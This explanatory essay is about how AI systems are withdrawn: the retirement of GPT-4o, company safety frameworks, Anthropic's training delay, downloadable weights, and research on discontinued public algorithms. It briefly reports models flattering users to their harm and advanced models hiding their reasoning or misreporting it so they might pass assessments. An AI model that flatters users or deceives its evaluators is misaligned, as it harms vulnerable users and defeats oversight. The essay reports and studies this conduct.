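OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers after strong protests. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, whose style the article calls people-pleasing. The style they missed was close to the fault that OpenAI had tried to correct in April.

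OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that some subscribers had needed more time in August to move their work, and that it had since given its newer models a warmer style and more settings for tone. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The share probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

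Business and education customers had longer than other users and could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model also stayed available through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software, so OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT without ending its supply.

People disagree about why OpenAI retired GPT-4o. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the decision to eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI's announcement mentions only usage and improvements to newer models. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API, where other companies could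 build companion chatbots on it. OpenAI would have had little reason to do that if it had thought the model too dangerous to offer.

Some users responded by trying to make their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The April rollback had returned people to a model they knew, but the retirement took that model away after they had adapted their work and habits to it. A newer model that scores better on tests won't necessarily suit a particular person. The users most attached to an overly agreeable model may also be the ones it harms most, so withdrawing it suddenly could hurt the people the withdrawal should protect. That risk is a good reason to give notice and offer help, which OpenAI did more carefully in 2026 than in 2025, but a weaker reason to keep a harmful model running.

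### What company safety frameworks promise

The largest AI companies also have written policies, called safety frameworks, on what they will do if a new model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These are the companies' own versions of a binding assessment. The trigger is usually what a model could do in the wrong hands or without supervision, rather than harm it has already done. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so GPT-4o's flattery would not have triggered one.

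Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Under the 2025 version, if Anthropic could not control the risk of a model already in use, it would replace that model with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

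In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Some of its other commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

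The company now publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks the benefits of its deployed models justify the risks. It can therefore find a serious risk and still conclude that the model should stay in use. It lists other goals in a public roadmap, but these are not "hard commitments".

The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how much judgment a trigger can require. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed. Suppose that better methods and more computing power together normally have the same effect each year as multiplying the computing power used to train a model by 9. Progress has doubled in speed if one year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic must then judge whether automated research plausibly caused a substantial part of the speedup. In February 2026, under an earlier threshold, the company decided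 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced rules that depend on two ratings, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is deployed, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that under the update, the company could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

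Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
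| Trigger | Model crosses a capability threshold | Model rated High or Critical | Model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Main consequence | Planned safeguards, and a published account of the risk | Sufficient safeguards before release, and during development if Critical | Adequate safety case before release |
| Who decides | The company | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A governance body inside the company |
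| Loosened | Dropped the unconditional commitment to pause (February 2026) | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky system (April 2025) | |
| Tightened | A trust that oversees the company's public mission can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers (April 2026) | Set stricter requirements for what counts as minimising a risk (April 2025) | Added reviews of some internal uses (September 2025) |

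All three companies concentrate on the decision to launch and are less specific about what would make them withdraw a model already in use. They also keep that decision for themselves.

### A Critical rating and a release

The most serious test of OpenAI's framework so far came on 7 August, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It acted before confirming that rating, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

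On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI had strengthened the protections against harmful hacking in the meantime.

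OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning. The framework did restrict the company's work, which is more than most of the assessments of public systems achieved. But its highest rating, like Level IV in Canada, does not prohibit a release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the new protections were sufficient. Someone who trusts that judgment can see a graded rule working as intended, but the only account of why the model was safe to release is the company's own.

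### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic went further in November 2026, although its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it follows human intentions and values) and to protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved.

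Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had decided to require a higher standard than it could then meet. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy by mid-November, but it is unclear whether this was related to the delay. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. That condition gives outsiders no measure for checking the decision when training restarts.

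The delay was easier because it came before a training run. The company had not yet paid for the run, so it had less of the past investment that made people reluctant to stop in the sunk-cost experiments. Even so, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always react badly to caution.

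Forecasters at the AI Futures Project said Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, though Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

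Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some think the problem can be solved, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

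Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face that summer supports this, since unreleased models were behind it. The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. If so, a model might pass an assessment it should have failed, and a rule about bad results would have no effect.

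### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could roll back and retire GPT-4o because people used the model through its servers. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them and has enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer again. "You can't roll these things back," Paul Roetzer said of such models in a Marketing AI Institute article.

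If OpenAI had published the April update as a downloadable model, it could have taken down the file and offered the previous version, but each user would have had to choose to switch. If 10,000 organisations had downloaded the update and 95 percent deleted it when asked, 500 would still have working copies, and any of them could pass one on. People also modify downloaded models and publish the results under new names. They can retrain a model to remove its refusals, and they don't have to run the filters a company runs on its own servers.

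The developer can end the licence for a model, but it then has to find the copies. The European Commission's power to recall a general-purpose model has the same limit, because an order to the provider does not erase files on other people's computers. A regulator can still act against a deployer it knows about, such as a hospital that uses the model to rank job applicants. That would protect the applicants but do little to stop someone secretly using a copy to plan an attack.

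Theft has the same effect as publication, which explains why Anthropic was willing to delay training to protect its weights.

The permanence of downloaded models also has advantages. If GPT-4o's devoted users had had copies, nobody could have taken it away from them, and a researcher can repeat an old experiment years later with the same model. But a serious finding has to come before the weights are published to have much effect. A developer could offer a new model only through its own servers for a few months, then publish the weights if no serious problem appeared. OpenAI's testers and trials missed the severity of the flattery, while ordinary use revealed it within three days, though rarer or better hidden dangers might take much longer to appear.

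### Rules their author can rewrite

Companies can change their own rules much faster than legislators can change a law. OpenAI promised new launch rules a week after it finished rolling out the April update. Anthropic clarified its rewritten policy about five weeks after publishing it, when readers pointed out ambiguities. The following month it revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months because the technical standards were late. If a law had fixed detailed thresholds in 2023, the tests it required might be useless by now because every new model would pass them or every new model would fail them.

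A company can use the same freedom to excuse itself. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It disclosed this and then extended the interval to six months, with the reasonable explanation that rushing tests makes them worse. In May 2025, eight days before it released the first model under one of its security standards, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that the standard had to protect against. Neither change was large, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a rule that it had to meet itself.

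Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy was more serious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, which he says raises the question of whether anyone can trust its other promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change.

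Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force for dangers such as biological weapons, because one company's pause may prevent few attacks if a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. The argument is much weaker for harm that a product does to its own users. The flattery from OpenAI's model would have harmed people no less if every other chatbot had flattered them too. The argument also gives each company a reason to continue because the others are, and leaves each to judge how careless the others are.

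The companies' conduct does not settle the dispute. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training, so a company can hold back without a binding rule. But it could also have started on time, and outsiders could not have accused it of breaking its word.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has partly closed this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. They can still rewrite the framework if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. Amodei wants federal law to go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have followed the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

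A smaller reform would let companies tighten their rules at once but loosen them only for models they have not begun to train. Under this reform, Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy in February 2026, but the old promise would have continued to cover the models it was already building.

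## What studies of many discontinued systems show

The cases so far show that an unfavorable assessment can help end a system, but not how often this happens. Three research teams each studied dozens of discontinued systems to find out why they ended, but none recorded whether a formal impact assessment came first. The closest available figure is that 12 of 61 systems ended partly because of a critical review by a government body.

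### The three collections

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled automated systems. They found the cases, mostly in 2020, by asking experts in different countries and searching press reports and government documents. Of the 61, 31 ended after going into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Excluding those 18, 72 percent of the cases ended after going into use.

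In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that people had wanted to end because of actual or possible harm. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and chose cases that were varied and well documented. When they wrote, 24 of the systems had ended in at least one place and 16 were still in use. They describe six stages in a campaign to end a system. A police pilot in Pittsburgh illustrates these stages.

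| Stage | What happens | Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns of the system or its harm | Researchers publish a paper in October 2018, 20 months after the pilot began |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Students request public records and find that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it policed |
| Dissemination | Critics spread the word | A petition in June 2020 gets about 3,600 signatures |
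| Dialogue | The owner responds | The city states that the pilot has ended |
| Decision | Someone with authority keeps, repairs or ends the system | The city council votes in September 2020 to ban predictive policing |
| Death | Use stops, and the owner deals with the consequences or ignores them | The ban also rules out a later return |

Campaigns can skip stages or go back to earlier ones. In the diagnosis stage, outsiders carry out a kind of impact assessment, often after deployment and without access to the system. Their findings can still influence decisions to abandon a technology. Many organisations that stopped selling or using facial recognition cited Gender Shades, an independent audit that found racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of commercial systems.

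Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the entries on how organisations had responded, and found 143 cases. They excluded 52, for example because the organisation had only updated the system or had brought it back. Of the 91 abandoned systems that remained, 77 (85 percent) ended after deployment.

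They also surveyed 28 people who build, manage or oversee AI systems. These practitioners described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had reached deployment, and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

### What brought the systems to an end

The table compares the main causes. The categories only roughly match, and most systems had more than one cause. The survey column includes the reasons practitioners gave to stop the five projects that continued.

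| Cause | Redden and colleagues (61 systems) | Chappidi and Singh, incident records (91) | Chappidi and Singh, survey (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance or development problems | 31 (51%) | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Criticism or protest | 26 (43%) | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Critical press coverage | 24 (39%) | Included in criticism | Not separate |
| Legal action or legal concerns | 19 (31%) | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
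| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 13 (21%) | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Critical government review | 12 (20%) | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Cost or lack of resources | Not recorded | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

Outside bodies, such as inspectors general, privacy commissioners, parliamentary committees and a national audit office, produced most of the 12 critical reviews. Almost all of the reviews came with critical press coverage. Such reviews differ from an agency's own assessment, so the share of systems that ended because of an agency's assessment could be well below 20 percent. It could also be higher, because an agency's evaluation may have contributed to ending some of the 31 systems that were stopped over poor performance. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tried out predictive policing software for four years and commissioned an independent evaluation, which informed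 its decision to stop.

Courts ended fewer systems than the table suggests. The 19 cases of legal action include nine in which a city council passed a ban. The other ten were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one became unnecessary because the agency had already stopped using the system. Lawsuits were slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

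Outside pressure seems to matter most for systems already in use. Redden and colleagues found that 18 of the 31 systems ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and that 17 involved critical press coverage. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners chose to end their systems themselves, but often after public criticism. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool for screening child welfare cases for four years when the Associated Press reported on similar tools. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop using it.

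Johnson and colleagues recorded who had criticised each system and whether the owner or a law ended it, but not whether anyone had formally assessed it. Their short case descriptions mention only a few assessments that might have been decisive. A New Zealand minister halted a model for predicting child abuse after research done for an ethics approval raised major concerns. Missouri published a planned algorithm for allocating home care, and outside researchers found that it would severely cut care for many residents. Both assessments came before deployment. In Chile, outside auditors found that a child protection system was measuring poverty more than danger to children, and the ministry rejected that finding.

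Chappidi and Singh's survey suggests one reason formal assessments rarely appear in these lists. Most of the practitioners knew of no set process for deciding whether to build a system. One had warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might invent some of those details, but the client wanted a product with AI in it and went ahead.

### Why the counts mislead

Incident databases record public failures. A company that quietly drops a hiring tool after a bad internal test will probably not appear in one, because no journalist hears about it. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose organisations in one country end 200 AI systems over five years, and a database records 90 percent of those that end in a scandal, 5 percent of those that end after an internal assessment, and 10 percent of the rest.

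| Cause | Systems ended | True share | In the database | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scandal | 30 | 15% | 27 | 64% |
| Internal assessment | 40 | 20% | 2 | 5% |
| Poor performance or cost | 130 | 65% | 13 | 31% |
| **Total** | **200** | **100%** | **42** | **100%** |

Assessments ended more systems than scandals did, though someone who had only the database would think that scandals ended more than 13 times as many as assessments.

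Even a complete list of discontinued systems would leave out those that should have ended but didn't. Suppose 400 systems in the same country received a bad assessment and 50 caused a scandal. The assessments ended 40 of the 400, or 10 percent, and the scandals ended 30 of the 50, or 60 percent. A scandal was therefore six times as likely to end a system, although assessments ended more systems in total. To find this out, a researcher would have to start with all the bad assessments and track what happened to each system, which none of the three teams did.

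The difference between Chappidi and Singh's two samples suggests that the distortion is real. Cost or lack of resources contributed to 4 percent of the endings in the public records but 53 percent of the cases in the survey. But the survey has its own biases. It was small, the researchers recruited people through professional networks, and many of the projects were internal business tools that newspapers would not have covered. Johnson and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including 16 systems still in use, but they chose only systems that somebody had publicly opposed.

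The three collections also overlap. Johnson and colleagues searched the database that Chappidi and Singh used. The Johnson and Redden collections both include a Dutch welfare fraud system and the predictive policing software PredPol. Agreement between the collections is therefore weaker evidence than if each team had found different systems.

The public explanation for discontinuing a system may also be incomplete. Critics accused Stanford University's language model Alpaca of spreading misinformation, but when the university took it offline, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost, according to Chappidi and Singh. An organisation may prefer to cite cost because it is less embarrassing than harm. In other cases, an unpublished assessment may have given officials the evidence they needed to end a system, while the press got the credit.

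### What remains after a shutdown

In 2020, the pandemic stopped students from sitting A-levels, the exams that largely decide who gets into university in Britain, so British exam boards used an algorithm to set grades. After protests, the boards withdrew the results and used teachers' assessments instead. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to argue that removing an algorithm does not necessarily undo its effects. One participant in the study said that the algorithm's "ghost" had "lived on in the revised output". Teachers had produced their assessments as inputs for the algorithm, so the replacement grades still came from a process built around it. The effects also reached well beyond Britain, since students take these exams in 160 countries, according to RTI, a technology research institute at Oxford.

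Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, divides what a system leaves behind into six kinds and gives a question for detecting each.

| Kind of debris | Question to ask after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from the system's past decisions? |
| Data | Do current records still contain its classifications? |
| Procedural | Do working procedures still assume that its outputs exist? |
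| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without it? |
| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for putting things right? |
| Legitimacy | Do people distrust the organisation even if the system never affected them? |

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who ended a deployed system did not reconsider its past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at rejected job applications, and child welfare offices did not reopen closed investigations. Two exceptions were the A-level grades and the settlement in Idaho, which guaranteed people their original care budgets.

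The system's scores can also remain in other records. Suppose a benefits office switches off a biased fraud model but leaves "high risk" on the files of 1,000 claimants. Caseworkers may keep checking those people more often and so find more errors among them than among similar claimants they don't check. A new model trained on the results may learn the old model's bias. Deleting a model, as the FTC required Rite Aid to do, does not by itself correct files that staff have already copied to other offices.

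Staffing is harder to restore than software. People who have spent years approving a system's recommendations may have lost the skill or confidence to decide alone, and an office may have dismissed those who could. When a court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to develop a new process quickly. Amsterdam had an easier choice over Smart Check because its caseworkers were still available. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a replacement while the system is still running.

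Redress is often partial or late. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to the hundreds of others whose care it had cut in the same way. Johnson and colleagues report that the Dutch government set compensation at €30,000 for each family it had falsely accused in the childcare benefits scandal. According to Frimpong, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments by 2021. Money could not fully repair the harm, since youth protection services had removed children from these families in more than 1,600 instances.

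There is much less evidence for the less visible kinds of debris. Frimpong's other main example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because the company could not reliably remove its bias against women. The tool may have changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants, but no public evidence shows whether it did, and Frimpong presents the case only as an illustration.

A discontinued product can also return elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica. It kept selling to other cities, and another police technology company bought some of its intellectual property in 2023. When one customer withdraws a product after a bad assessment, the findings protect people in other cities only if the police there hear about them.

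### How to wind a system down

Frimpong proposes a protocol of 13 steps, each of which should leave documents that an auditor can check. In plain terms, the organisation should:

1. Define what triggers the withdrawal, and record who authorised it.
2. Preserve the system's outputs, decision logs and data.
3. Document what the system was meant to do and how staff actually used it.
4. Review its failures and near misses.
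5. Check whether its labels and scores have contaminated other records.
6. Find procedures that still depend on it.
7. Test whether staff can do the work without it.
8. Look for continuing distrust, unfairness or exclusion, for example in complaints.
9. Let affected people challenge past decisions and seek correction or compensation.
10. Name an officer responsible for the remaining risks.
11. Correct the records, rewrite the procedures and retrain the staff.
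12. Tell the public what failed and what has changed.
13. Build the lessons into future purchasing and audits.

The organisation has to take the second step before it deletes anything, because the logs show whom the system harmed. It can restrict access to the logs so that nobody uses them for new decisions, and delete them once it has settled the claims.

The ninth step may not go far enough, because it does not expressly require the organisation to contact the people affected. If a fraud model wrongly flagged 1,800 people and only 10 percent of them appeal, 1,620 will get nothing. Many may not know that software was used in their case. An organisation that still has its logs can usually identify everyone the system flagged, review those cases itself and write to those wrongly flagged.

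Frimpong doubts that many organisations will adopt the protocol voluntarily, since they would have to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. Regulators could require it, or large customers could write it into their contracts. Frimpong also suggests legal protection for organisations that report their failures honestly, as in aviation, where people report more mistakes because the rules partly protect them from punishment. That protection would need limits, because a claimant who wrongly lost benefits may need the same report to get the money back.
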